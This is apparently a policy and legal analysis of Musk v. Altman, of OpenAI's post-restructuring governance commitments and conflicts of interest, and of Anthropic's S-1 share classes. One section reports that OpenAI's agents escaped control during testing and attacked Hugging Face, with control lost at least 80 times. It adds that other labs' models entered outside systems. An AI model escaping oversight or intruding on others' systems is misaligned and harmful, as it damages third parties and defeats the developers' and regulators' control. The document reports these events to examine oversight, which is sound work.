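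The judge offered to hold a fast trial on the conversion in the fall of 2025. By April 2025 the date had moved to March 2026, according to Law360, and the antitrust claims were on hold indefinitely. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, about six months before a jury heard any evidence. If Musk had won, the judge would have had to consider undoing a finished deal, which is much harder than delaying one. The ruling may still have influenced the outcome. It came two months before OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control, and it showed the company and both attorneys general that a federal judge took the charity claim seriously.

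In August 2025 the judge permanently dismissed three of Musk's claims against OpenAI, including two for racketeering, but let OpenAI countersue him over what OpenAI called a "sham bid" for its assets (Daily Journal, *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment*, 2025). Musk dropped his fraud claims days before jury selection (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026). The remaining claims were breach of charitable trust, Microsoft's alleged help with that breach, and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit.

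Musk asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board, end the company's for-profit status and award hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Tabios (2026) put the suit at $150 billion in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In April 2026 Musk asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity instead of to him.

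### The trial and the time limits

Nine jurors took their seats in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and heard three weeks of testimony. The claims were "equitable", a type judges traditionally decide without a jury, so the verdict was advisory and Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", as quoted by The Ringer (2026).

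A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, partly because memories fade and documents disappear. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The Ringer reverses these limits, but the cutoff dates in International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) confirm the order given here. Musk filed in August 2024, and the cutoffs were August 2021 for breach of charitable trust and August 2022 for unjust enrichment. A third cutoff, in November 2021, presumably applied to Microsoft, which Musk added to the case in November 2024.

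Musk therefore lost if his claims arose before those dates. The limitations period in such cases generally starts when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the harm. OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in 2019, more than two years before the earliest cutoff, which may explain why the jury decided quickly.

When a lab openly announces a change, the time limit for challenging it in court starts to run, and a donor who waits to see how things turn out may lose the right to sue. That is fair to the lab, which should be able to rely on arrangements nobody challenged. But a charity can drift from its purpose in small steps over many years, and the donor may not think any single step is worth a lawsuit until it's too late.

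California gives its attorney general ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust, so Bonta or a successor is not necessarily barred from raising events that were too old for Musk to sue over. Bonta's promise not to object to the recapitalization is a bigger obstacle than the time limit, at least as long as what OpenAI told him proves accurate.

### What the verdict left undecided

The jurors had to decide first whether Musk had missed the deadlines and, if he had, skip the remaining questions, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language analysis of the case. They never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, whether anyone had unjustly enriched themselves, or whether Microsoft had helped. The judge's order of 20 May adopted their findings and did not rule on the merits.

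OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk said there was no question that Altman and Greg Brockman had stolen a charity and that only the timing was in dispute. Both men overstated the result, because a finding that a claim came too late doesn't establish why the plaintiff sued or whether the claim was true.

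The public lost the most from this outcome. Ray Seilie, a trial lawyer quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), pointed out that the trial never resolved how far a nonprofit may change its structure after making promises to donors and the public, which was the main question in the case. The attorneys general didn't resolve it either when they settled their review by agreement. Future labs that start as charities will therefore have no ruling to guide them, although there is plenty of commentary on the subject.

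Musk immediately announced an appeal, but a party normally can't appeal while other parts of the case are still open. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which would let him take them to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, before the rest of the case ends. According to Mondaq's account, which covers filings up to 10 August 2026, the judge had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Reports that summer of an appeal by xAI concerned a different lawsuit, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

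An appeal would be hard to win. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the date by which Musk knew enough to sue is largely a question of fact. The judge suggested he might have difficulty on appeal, according to Fortune (2026). Even if he won the appeal, the most likely result would be more proceedings in her court rather than a ruling on OpenAI's conduct.

The antitrust claims are still pending. Musk and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out competitors by discouraging investors from funding them and by making exclusive deals over technology and computing power. In June 2026 the judge doubted that these claims could succeed, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for further arguments instead of dismissing them. She had already said after the trial that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk,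 doubts remain about US antitrust claims*).

On 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims, as reported in MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). The mediation also covers OpenAI's counterclaims, which Musk and xAI formally denied on 10 August. Proctor is to help manage the antitrust case if mediation fails. The public may learn very little from a successful mediation, because the talks are confidential and he has to tell the court only whether they took place and whether they resolved the dispute.

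### What discovery made public

Musk lost, but the public learned more from his lawsuit about how OpenAI's leaders had made decisions than it had from any regulator. The best-known documents were Brockman's private journals from 2017, in which he wondered what would get him to $1 billion and wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk. OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had quoted the entries selectively. Because the journals had been disclosed, readers could at least compare the extracts with OpenAI's version of the context.

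Former directors also gave sworn accounts in the case. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who voted to remove Altman in 2023, testified about a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Until then, the public had relied mostly on the board's short statement that Altman had not been consistently candid. Sworn testimony can be wrong, and Sutskever had taken part in a bitter dispute, but the other side's lawyers could question him about his account.

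Some of the evidence concerned OpenAI's original design. The Verge's (2026) list of exhibits includes a June 2015 email exchange in which Altman proposed five people to govern the lab, including himself and Musk. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". The exchange is useful for judging the later restructuring because it records what the founders intended before they had investors to satisfy.

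Zico Kolter's testimony about the Safety and Security Committee's two requests for a delay was probably the most valuable for understanding how OpenAI works now. OpenAI could have published this information itself. Trial evidence also showed some executives' holdings in other companies, which matter for judging conflicts of interest.

Court proceedings can also reveal information about the plaintiff's own lab. Under cross-examination on 30 April in his suit against OpenAI, Musk answered "Partly" when asked whether his company xAI had trained its Grok chatbot on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

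People far from Oakland could listen to live audio of the trial on YouTube from 4 May, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026). Musk had finished testifying by then, so the stream did not include his testimony.

The public sees only part of what discovery produces, because the parties exchange far more documents than they use, and those not filed with the court or shown at trial normally stay private. The parties can also ask the judge to seal business secrets, though she needs strong reasons to hide evidence that bears on the outcome. In March 2026 she had the parties negotiate over Microsoft's proprietary documents, as recorded in *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how representative the published material is.

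The subject of a lawsuit also limits what information becomes public. Gonzalez Rogers allowed evidence about xAI's structure and its competition with OpenAI, but would not allow a mini-trial about xAI. She also ruled that the risk of human extinction from AI was outside the scope of the case. Much of the evidence concerned promises from OpenAI's early years, which are little help in valuing the 2025 exchange.

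A trial can also produce a lot of trivia. The exhibits included receipts for Tesla cars, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* (2026), and an earlier release contained a text in which Altman asked Zilis whether he should praise Musk in public. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun document" had appeared. That is a fair description of the contest between the two men, but it undervalues the journals and Kolter's testimony, which can inform the public without proving that anyone broke the law.

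### When a competitor brings the case

OpenAI had good reasons to distrust Musk's motives. The remedies he wanted would have removed his rival's chief executive and made it much harder for OpenAI to raise money. Gonzalez Rogers noted in March 2025 that Musk's offer for OpenAI's assets undermined his claim of irreparable harm. His later request to send any damages to the charity addressed the suspicion that he wanted the money, but xAI would still have benefited from a weaker OpenAI.

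Musk's defenders can argue that nobody else could or would have brought the case. The nonprofit's directors had approved the restructuring. Twelve former employees could only ask to file a brief. California Attorney General Rob Bonta declined to join Musk's suit or let him sue on the state's behalf, and he and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings preferred to negotiate. Other donors gave most of OpenAI's early cash donations, but none of them sued.

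This reply is persuasive about disclosure. Brockman's journals are authentic no matter who asked for them, and Altman had to answer under oath whether or not Musk wanted to hurt OpenAI. A plaintiff's motives do affect which documents the lawyers look for and which extracts they publicize, so readers should be careful with the selection. But OpenAI's own lawyers were also present and could supply what Musk's side had left out.

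The reply is much weaker as a defense of the remedies. A court that wanted to protect the charity might not choose the measures that best suited a competitor, and Musk had little reason to ask for modest ones, such as a fuller account of the valuation. His timing also hurt the public interest. A donor with no rival company who sued soon after 2019 might have obtained a ruling on whether OpenAI could restructure as it did.

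The attorney general could make the public less dependent on someone like Musk by granting relator status to a group with no commercial interest in the result. The group could then demand documents. The state would keep control of the case, which should prevent most of the frivolous suits that the standing rules exist to stop. Bonta was probably right to refuse relator status to the owner of a competing lab, but the same objection would not apply to a disinterested group.

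## Whether OpenAI's commitments were kept in the first year

Only the state can enforce the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). Everyone else has to judge OpenAI's compliance from what the company, the state and a few trial witnesses have made public. By the end of the first year, on 28 October 2026, OpenAI had clearly met its one firm deadline, but outsiders could not check many of its other commitments.

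Campaigners have published two assessments. Not For Private Gain reviewed the terms one by one in early September 2026, and the website *OpenAI Report Card* graded the company in October. The site probably belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, because it quotes its own May 2026 letter to Attorney General Rob Bonta, and the coalition wrote to him that year about revisiting the agreement. Both groups had opposed OpenAI's plans, so their claims are best checked against the memorandum. The *Report Card* is the less careful of the two. For example, it states that the agreement requires OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit, but the company's directors have to do so only on safety and security issues.

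Not For Private Gain rated 20 commitments. It found OpenAI compliant with five and "presumed compliant" with eight, which mostly meant that nothing public suggested a breach. It found that OpenAI might be breaking three: the duty to consider only the mission on safety issues, the promise of resources for the nonprofit, and the requirement for independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

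| Commitment (paragraph) | What was due | What happened by late 2026 | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another director who serves only on the nonprofit's board (14) | By 28 October 2026 | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September | Yes |
| Public report on the mission (17) | At least once a year | None by early September, and apparently none since | Yes |
| Meetings with the attorney general (18) | Twice a year with the nonprofit, four times with the company | Unknown | No |
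| 21 days' notice of major changes (19) | Before the nonprofit consents to one | No known change has required notice | Partly: amendments to the company's certificate are public, but the notices are not |
| Training for directors on both boards (21) | Every year | Unknown | No |
| Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases (11) | At all times | The chair testified to two formal requests for a delay | Only through testimony |
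| Staff and resources for the nonprofit (13) | Whatever it reasonably needs | No known staff for overseeing the company | No, because the contract is private |
| Majority of independent directors at the company (15) | At all times | Depends on who counts as independent | Partly: the directors' names are public, but the board's reasoning is not |
| Conflict-of-interest policies and three independent committees (16) | From the restructuring onward | OpenAI has not disclosed the policy's details or confirmed who sits on the committees | No |

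It is unclear whether the missing public report is a breach, because the memorandum requires one "at least annually" but gives no date. Not For Private Gain expected the first soon after late October. OpenAI could argue that a report on calendar year 2026, published early in 2027, would be soon enough, though the public would then have waited well over a year for the first annual report.

The notice rule probably hasn't applied yet, but it could if OpenAI listed on the stock market and wanted to alter the nonprofit's Class N rights to suit new investors. OpenAI now plans to list in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N rights and the committee's contractual powers would survive a listing.

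The meetings and the training are the least visible commitments, and OpenAI could easily fix this. Publishing the meeting dates would show whether the meetings took place without revealing what the two sides discussed.

### Directors with two sets of duties

When the restructuring closed, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, bringing the overlap to nine of the nonprofit's ten directors. Christiano then joined only the nonprofit's board, so the overlap became nine of eleven.

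Christiano is a stronger choice than the memorandum required, since it set no qualifications for the post. He works on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and he led that research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would also join the Safety and Security Committee and attend the company's board as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

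The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, made at the last minute. One extra director is the minimum, but OpenAI named Christiano seven weeks before the deadline, and nothing obliged it to pick a safety researcher or put him on the committee. The more serious criticism is that Christiano and Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, have two votes out of 11, so the nine directors who sit on both boards can outvote them on anything.

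Those nine owe duties to both the charity and the company, and these duties can conflict. In July 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had proposed that several AI companies each give the US government 5% of their equity. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI has not clarified whether its 5% would come from new shares or from existing ones, which could include the Foundation's.

Suppose the Foundation owns 22% of the company and the government is to receive 5%. If the company issued new shares to the government, every existing stockholder's percentage would shrink, and the Foundation's would fall to 20.9%. If the Foundation gave the government some of its own shares instead, its stake would fall to 17%, and the other stockholders would lose nothing. A director thinking about the company's investors might well prefer the second option. As a director of the nonprofit, the same person would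 have to reject it unless the gift served the mission.

In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also joined, apparently with company money. Helping workers probably fits the Foundation's mission, but if OpenAI's company would otherwise have paid, the charity has saved it an expense. Most of the directors who should notice this also sit on the company's board.

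The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which means that the director discloses the interest and takes no part in the decision. If one director owns shares in a supplier, for example, the others can decide without that person. Recusal works badly for overlapping boards, because nine directors have the same conflict, and only Kolter and Christiano would be left if they all stepped aside. The nonprofit could let those two decide, with their own lawyers, whenever the charity's interests differ from the company's. Before September, only one director would have been left to decide.

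Little is known outside OpenAI about its recusal rules. The memorandum calls for "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but does not specify when directors must recuse themselves. The only recusal OpenAI announced with Christiano's appointment applies to his other job, at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. This protects the government from favoritism but does not cover the nonprofit's dealings with the company.

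### The safety committee's authority and staff

Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is still the best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee uses its power. He testified that, besides making the two formal requests for a delay, the committee had held up other models by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain therefore rated OpenAI compliant on this point.

That seems fair, but the evidence is thin. The public doesn't know when the delays took place, so some may have come before the memorandum. The company also went along with the committee's requests. The committee has apparently never had to order a halt against management's wishes, which would be the real test of its authority.

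OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is more independent than it used to be. When the board created it in May 2024, Sam Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024), so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own safety decisions. The chair now has to come from outside the company's board. But Kolter and Christiano are the only directors who serve solely on the nonprofit's board, so any other director on the committee also has duties to the company.

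OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or confirmed that it remains in force. As of early September 2026, the company also had not updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, though it announced in August that it would. The April 2025 version predates the restructuring and doesn't mention the committee's power to stop a release.

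Staffing looks like a bigger weakness. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit works full-time on overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the hires it announced were mainly for grantmaking and general operations. In September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not be his full view of the nonprofit's role, but it is an odd description of a body whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

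Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to supply whatever people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and it gives the Foundation's board the final word in a dispute. The *Report Card* is wrong to claim that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. If the committee lacks staff, the most likely explanation is that the Foundation's board has not insisted on them. The overlap between the two boards may explain why, because most of the people who would make the request also sit on the company's board.

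The *Report Card* also claims that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. But the closures it describes took place over roughly two years, and OpenAI disbanded one of the four teams, Superalignment, in 2024, before the restructuring. The memorandum doesn't oblige OpenAI to keep any particular team. The closures may still be a bad sign, particularly because the committee has no known staff of its own and presumably depends on the company's experts.

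In 2025, Not For Private Gain proposed five signs that would show OpenAI was taking the new structure seriously. A year later, the company had clearly shown one of them by appointing a new nonprofit director with relevant expertise.

### Outside holdings and the inquiries into them

Recusal rules matter more at OpenAI than at many companies because its leaders own large stakes in businesses it deals with. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which links to court documents and press reports, Musk's lawsuit revealed that Altman held more than $2 billion in about nine such companies. About $1.7 billion was in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that was in talks to supply OpenAI with power. Roughly two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares.

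The charity has a direct interest in the terms of these deals. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $100 million, a 22% stockholder would bear about $22 million of the loss, while anyone who owned part of the supplier would gain.

The *Report Card* calls the deals "a pattern of self-dealing". The holdings show conflicts of interest, but self-dealing means that someone used a position at OpenAI for private gain. Establishing that would require knowing who negotiated and approved each contract and whether the price was fair. Delaware law allows a company to do business with firms its directors own if informed directors with no stake in the deal approve it. OpenAI may have obtained such approval for its dealings with Cerebras. The *Report Card* doesn't discuss this possibility, and its account of the holdings includes no response from OpenAI.

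The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinize Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Neither step is a finding of wrongdoing. OpenAI's general position is still what Taylor said when the restructuring closed, that the company has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". That does not answer specific questions about Helion or Cerebras. A better answer would list the deals in which a director or executive had a stake and name those who recused themselves.

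The holdings also bear on whether a majority of the company's directors are independent, as paragraph 15 requires. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman, through his investments;
- Taylor, who runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models;
- D'Angelo, who runs Quora, a major customer;
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers;
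- Vélez and Vince, who run Nubank and BNY, both customers.

All six are among the nine directors on the company's board. Eight of the nine are independent if the test excludes only employees and managers, but only three are if a commercial tie is also disqualifying. The memorandum lets the board choose the test, so OpenAI can probably formally comply whatever outsiders think of its directors' ties. Some ties are also much weaker than others. A chief executive whose bank buys software from OpenAI has less reason to favor the company than someone with a billion-dollar personal investment in a supplier would.

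### The mission statement and the tax returns

Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in the nonprofit's annual tax returns and counted six changes in nine years. In the 2016 and 2017 returns, OpenAI's goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". A later version included the word "safely", which was missing from the 2024 return. The mission on the OpenAI Foundation's website is now "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

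The *Report Card* treats the missing word as a change to the nonprofit's mission, made as part of the restructuring. That is misleading, because the nonprofit's legal purpose had not changed, and paragraph 3 of the memorandum preserves it.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, made a better version of the criticism when he told Fortune that it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. The company's certificate does give directors a separate legal duty to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. But this duty limits the reasons they may act on and doesn't set a level of safety they must reach. A mission that promised to develop AI "safely" would have given a court or an attorney general something more definite to enforce.

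Form 990, the public return that most large American charities file every year, covers more than a charity's mission. It shows the charity's assets, the larger grants it made and who received them, what it paid its directors and senior staff, and some of its dealings with insiders and related companies. The charity must also report whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy and how it enforces that policy, but it doesn't have to attach the policy itself. OpenAI's public beneficiaries could use the return to check, for example, how much the Foundation gave to RAISE US.

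Form 990 has two serious limitations here. It covers the Foundation but not the company, which has most of OpenAI's money and staff and whose own tax return is confidential. It also arrives late, because a charity can extend its deadline to mid-November of the following year. The Foundation's return for 2026, its first full year under the new structure, may not appear until November 2027.

That return should give some idea of how fast the Foundation is spending. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to give away at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain pointed out that this was less than 1% of the Foundation's wealth, which the group put at close to $200 billion, and that the law would require a private foundation to pay out about 5%, or $10 billion. A new organization can't easily spend that much well in its first year. But Taylor had defended exchanging the profit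 caps for stock partly by arguing that the nonprofit would get money before AGI arrived, and that advantage is small if the Foundation doesn't spend the money.

### California's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was the first serious test of whether the nonprofit and the state could supervise the company's safety decisions. Both seem to have had little influence until the attack was over.

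The memorandum gives the attorney general no right to hear promptly about a safety incident. The 21-day notices cover changes to OpenAI's structure and headquarters location. In paragraph 18, OpenAI promises "timely information" about its operations, but in connection with meetings that can be three months apart. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. It is unknown whether Bonta heard any earlier than the public.

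The Safety and Security Committee's role is also unclear. OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, but Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September, according to the Ukrainian article *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). The agents escaped while OpenAI was testing unreleased models, and the memorandum defines the committee's power over releases much more clearly than its power over testing. If the committee thought testing was outside its authority, the attorneys general need to know, because they could ask OpenAI to amend the terms.

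Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, then issued a subpoena, and on 16 November sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", together with blog posts and some redacted messages.

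OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed out that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the organizations affected. He also argued that the lawsuit singled OpenAI out for a problem that every major lab has found. Anthropic's and Meta's models did get into other organizations' systems in 2026, though Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's incident the most serious.

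If the complaint is accurate about the subpoenas, it reflects badly on the memorandum. Bonta had negotiated regular access to OpenAI's senior staff, but a year later he was complaining that he couldn't get basic answers from the company. A more innocent explanation is that any company facing a possible lawsuit will have its lawyers check what it hands over. Even so, the memorandum is not much use for supervising safety if it works only when nothing has gone wrong.

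Bonta's reported claims, public nuisance and unfair competition, rely on laws that apply to ordinary businesses, so he could have made them against a lab that had never signed a memorandum. To prove a breach of the safety rule, the state would have to show what the directors had considered when they made their decisions, and it may not have had the records. Meanwhile, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) had joined other states in writing to OpenAI about the attack, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) had issued a subpoena, so officials with no special agreement were asking many of the same questions.

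Suing the Foundation is awkward for Bonta because he also represents the public the charity is meant to benefit. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of charitable assets, and a penalty on the company would reduce the value of the Foundation's shares. Court orders that changed how OpenAI tests its models would avoid most of this problem.

On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin evaluating its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the program's rules on publication and on the assessors' conflicts of interest. The public could learn more about OpenAI's safety practices from this program than it has so far from anything in the memorandum. But the assessors' job is to examine the technology, and they are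 unlikely to report whether the directors kept their two roles separate or whether the committee had enough staff.

The lawsuit could provide some of that missing information. If it reaches discovery, the state can ask for the committee's minutes and the papers its members received before July. Those records should show what the committee knew about the earlier escapes, and whether anyone weighed the downsides of stopping the tests against the risk of letting them continue.

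## What a stock market listing makes public

Securities law gives a lab much less choice about what to disclose than OpenAI had in its dealings with the attorneys general. Before a company sells shares to the public, it must publish a long account of its business, owners, finances and risks, which it must then keep up to date. The rules exist to protect investors, but anyone can read the documents for free.

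Anthropic's listing is the best evidence so far of what this adds, because until 2026 outsiders knew fairly little about how its trust worked.

### From a confidential draft to regular reports

A company that wants to list its shares usually starts by privately sending the SEC a draft of its registration document, called a Form S-1. The SEC's staff send written comments asking the company to explain, correct or add things, and the company revises the draft. Since 2017 the SEC has let companies of any size submit drafts privately. A company that decides not to list before it files publicly can keep its accounts from its competitors.

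On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had submitted a draft S-1, which gave it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review". The announcement didn't include a price or number of shares. Securities rules favor such short notices, because a company may not promote its shares before investors can read the S-1. A lab that has started the process may therefore have legal reasons to tell the public less than it did before.

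The public version followed on 26 October, nearly five months later. A company has to file publicly at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, and Anthropic's filing was public for 24 days before trading began. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carried the usual warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and it left the price range blank. Anthropic filled such gaps in later amendments.

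The SEC's staff check whether a company has disclosed what the rules require. They do not judge whether its shares are a good investment or its governance is sensible, and Anthropic had to state on the front page that no regulator had approved or disapproved the shares. The SEC publishes its comments and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends, so Anthropic's will appear in mid-December 2026 at the earliest. These letters could be useful because they show what a company disclosed only after the SEC asked.

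After listing, a company must publish an annual report with audited accounts, shorter reports during the year, and a notice within four business days of certain events, such as a director's departure, a change of control or an amendment to the certificate of incorporation. No item on the SEC's list of these events specifically covers a new trustee at Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the trust is separate from the company. Anthropic has announced some appointments anyway, including that of former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke.

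Investors can enforce these duties themselves. Someone who bought shares under a registration statement that misstated or omitted a material fact can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive. This right doesn't extend to members of the public who relied on the statement but bought no shares.

### What counts as material

Much of securities disclosure depends on whether a fact is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Courts apply the same idea to decisions to buy or sell. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

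A lab must disclose many matters of public concern under this test because they also affect its investors. In the thezvi blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. He also took its core business plan to be recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI, and reported that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Such a plan matters as much to people who worry about losing control of AI as it does to investors.

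The test works badly when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage to hospitals and other businesses, and a court would make the lab pay $20 billion of it. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the expected cost to the lab is only $200 million, about 0.01% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. An investor could therefore reasonably ignore a risk that a hospital could not.

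The lab would probably include a warning anyway, because warnings take little effort to write and help to defend against lawsuits. But a general statement that models may cause harm is much less informative than a count of how often they nearly did. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's S-1 mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary problem, and he thought the company was playing down the danger. The document's purpose may partly explain this, since investors have little use for a warning about an event that would make every share worthless.

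As a company grows, a given fact also becomes less likely to be material. A $20 billion contract like the one OpenAI signed with Cerebras would be decisive for a company worth $40 billion, but it is just over 1% of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. A small sum can still be material if, for example, it reveals dishonesty. The SEC also has fixed rules requiring some disclosures. A company must describe any deal worth more than $120,000 in which a director, senior executive or large stockholder has a direct or indirect material interest.

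### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic called its structure "novel" in the S-1. The structure separates the right to profits from the right to vote and splits the voting rights among several groups.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, the founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
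| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

OpenAI's Class N shares give the OpenAI Foundation its power to appoint directors. Anthropic's Class N is almost the opposite, and its control shares are Classes F and T. As Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the percentages for these two classes can't be added together because they apply to different decisions. The trust votes only on its own directors, while the founders' company votes on the other directors and on general stockholder matters.

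### A vote that public stockholders cannot win

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish how many times it has delayed a model for safety reasons. There are 10 billion Class A shares, the founders own none of them, and every holder votes in favor. The founders oppose the proposal.

The single Class F share must carry 50.1% of all votes, so it has 10.04 billion votes, and the proposal loses by 50.1% to 49.9%. If Anthropic then sold another 5 billion Class A shares to the public, the Class F share would have 15.06 billion votes and the result would be the same. Founders with ordinary high-vote stock usually lose some voting power when their company issues more shares, but these founders do not.

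The real margin would be wider because the founders also own Class A shares. The amended prospectus listed them as holding about 1.7 billion, including some options and stock awards, according to figures in Financial Express. At the offering price of $83, these were worth about $141 billion, roughly a tenth of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters had expected. The founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders with about a tenth of the economic interest.

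Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains that a majority of Founder LLC's seven members decides how to cast the whole Class F vote, so any four founders can direct it. Anthropic warned Class A buyers that they could not change the outcome of a general vote "regardless of how they vote". Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of the LLC and has no say in how it votes.

Public stockholders could still win in two situations. First, if the continuing founders cannot form a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as Class A, according to Popular AI. Suppose one founder has left, the other six split evenly, and 60% of Class A votes favor a proposal. Class F would also vote 60% in favor, and the proposal would pass. Second, Delaware law generally gives a class of stockholders its own vote on a charter amendment that would make its special rights worse,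 so the founders probably could not use Class F alone to take such rights away from Class A.

### When fewer than three founders remain

The founders' majority is not permanent, because the Class F share will cease to exist once most of the co-founders are no longer involved, according to the Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Until then, each departure leaves the power with fewer people. Three founders could direct the majority of general votes if five remained, and two could do so if only three remained and the share was still in force.

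If only two founders remained and the Class F share had ended, Class A holders would have all of the general votes, up from 49.9%. The pension fund's proposal would pass if most of them supported it, and they could also choose the directors whom the trust does not elect.

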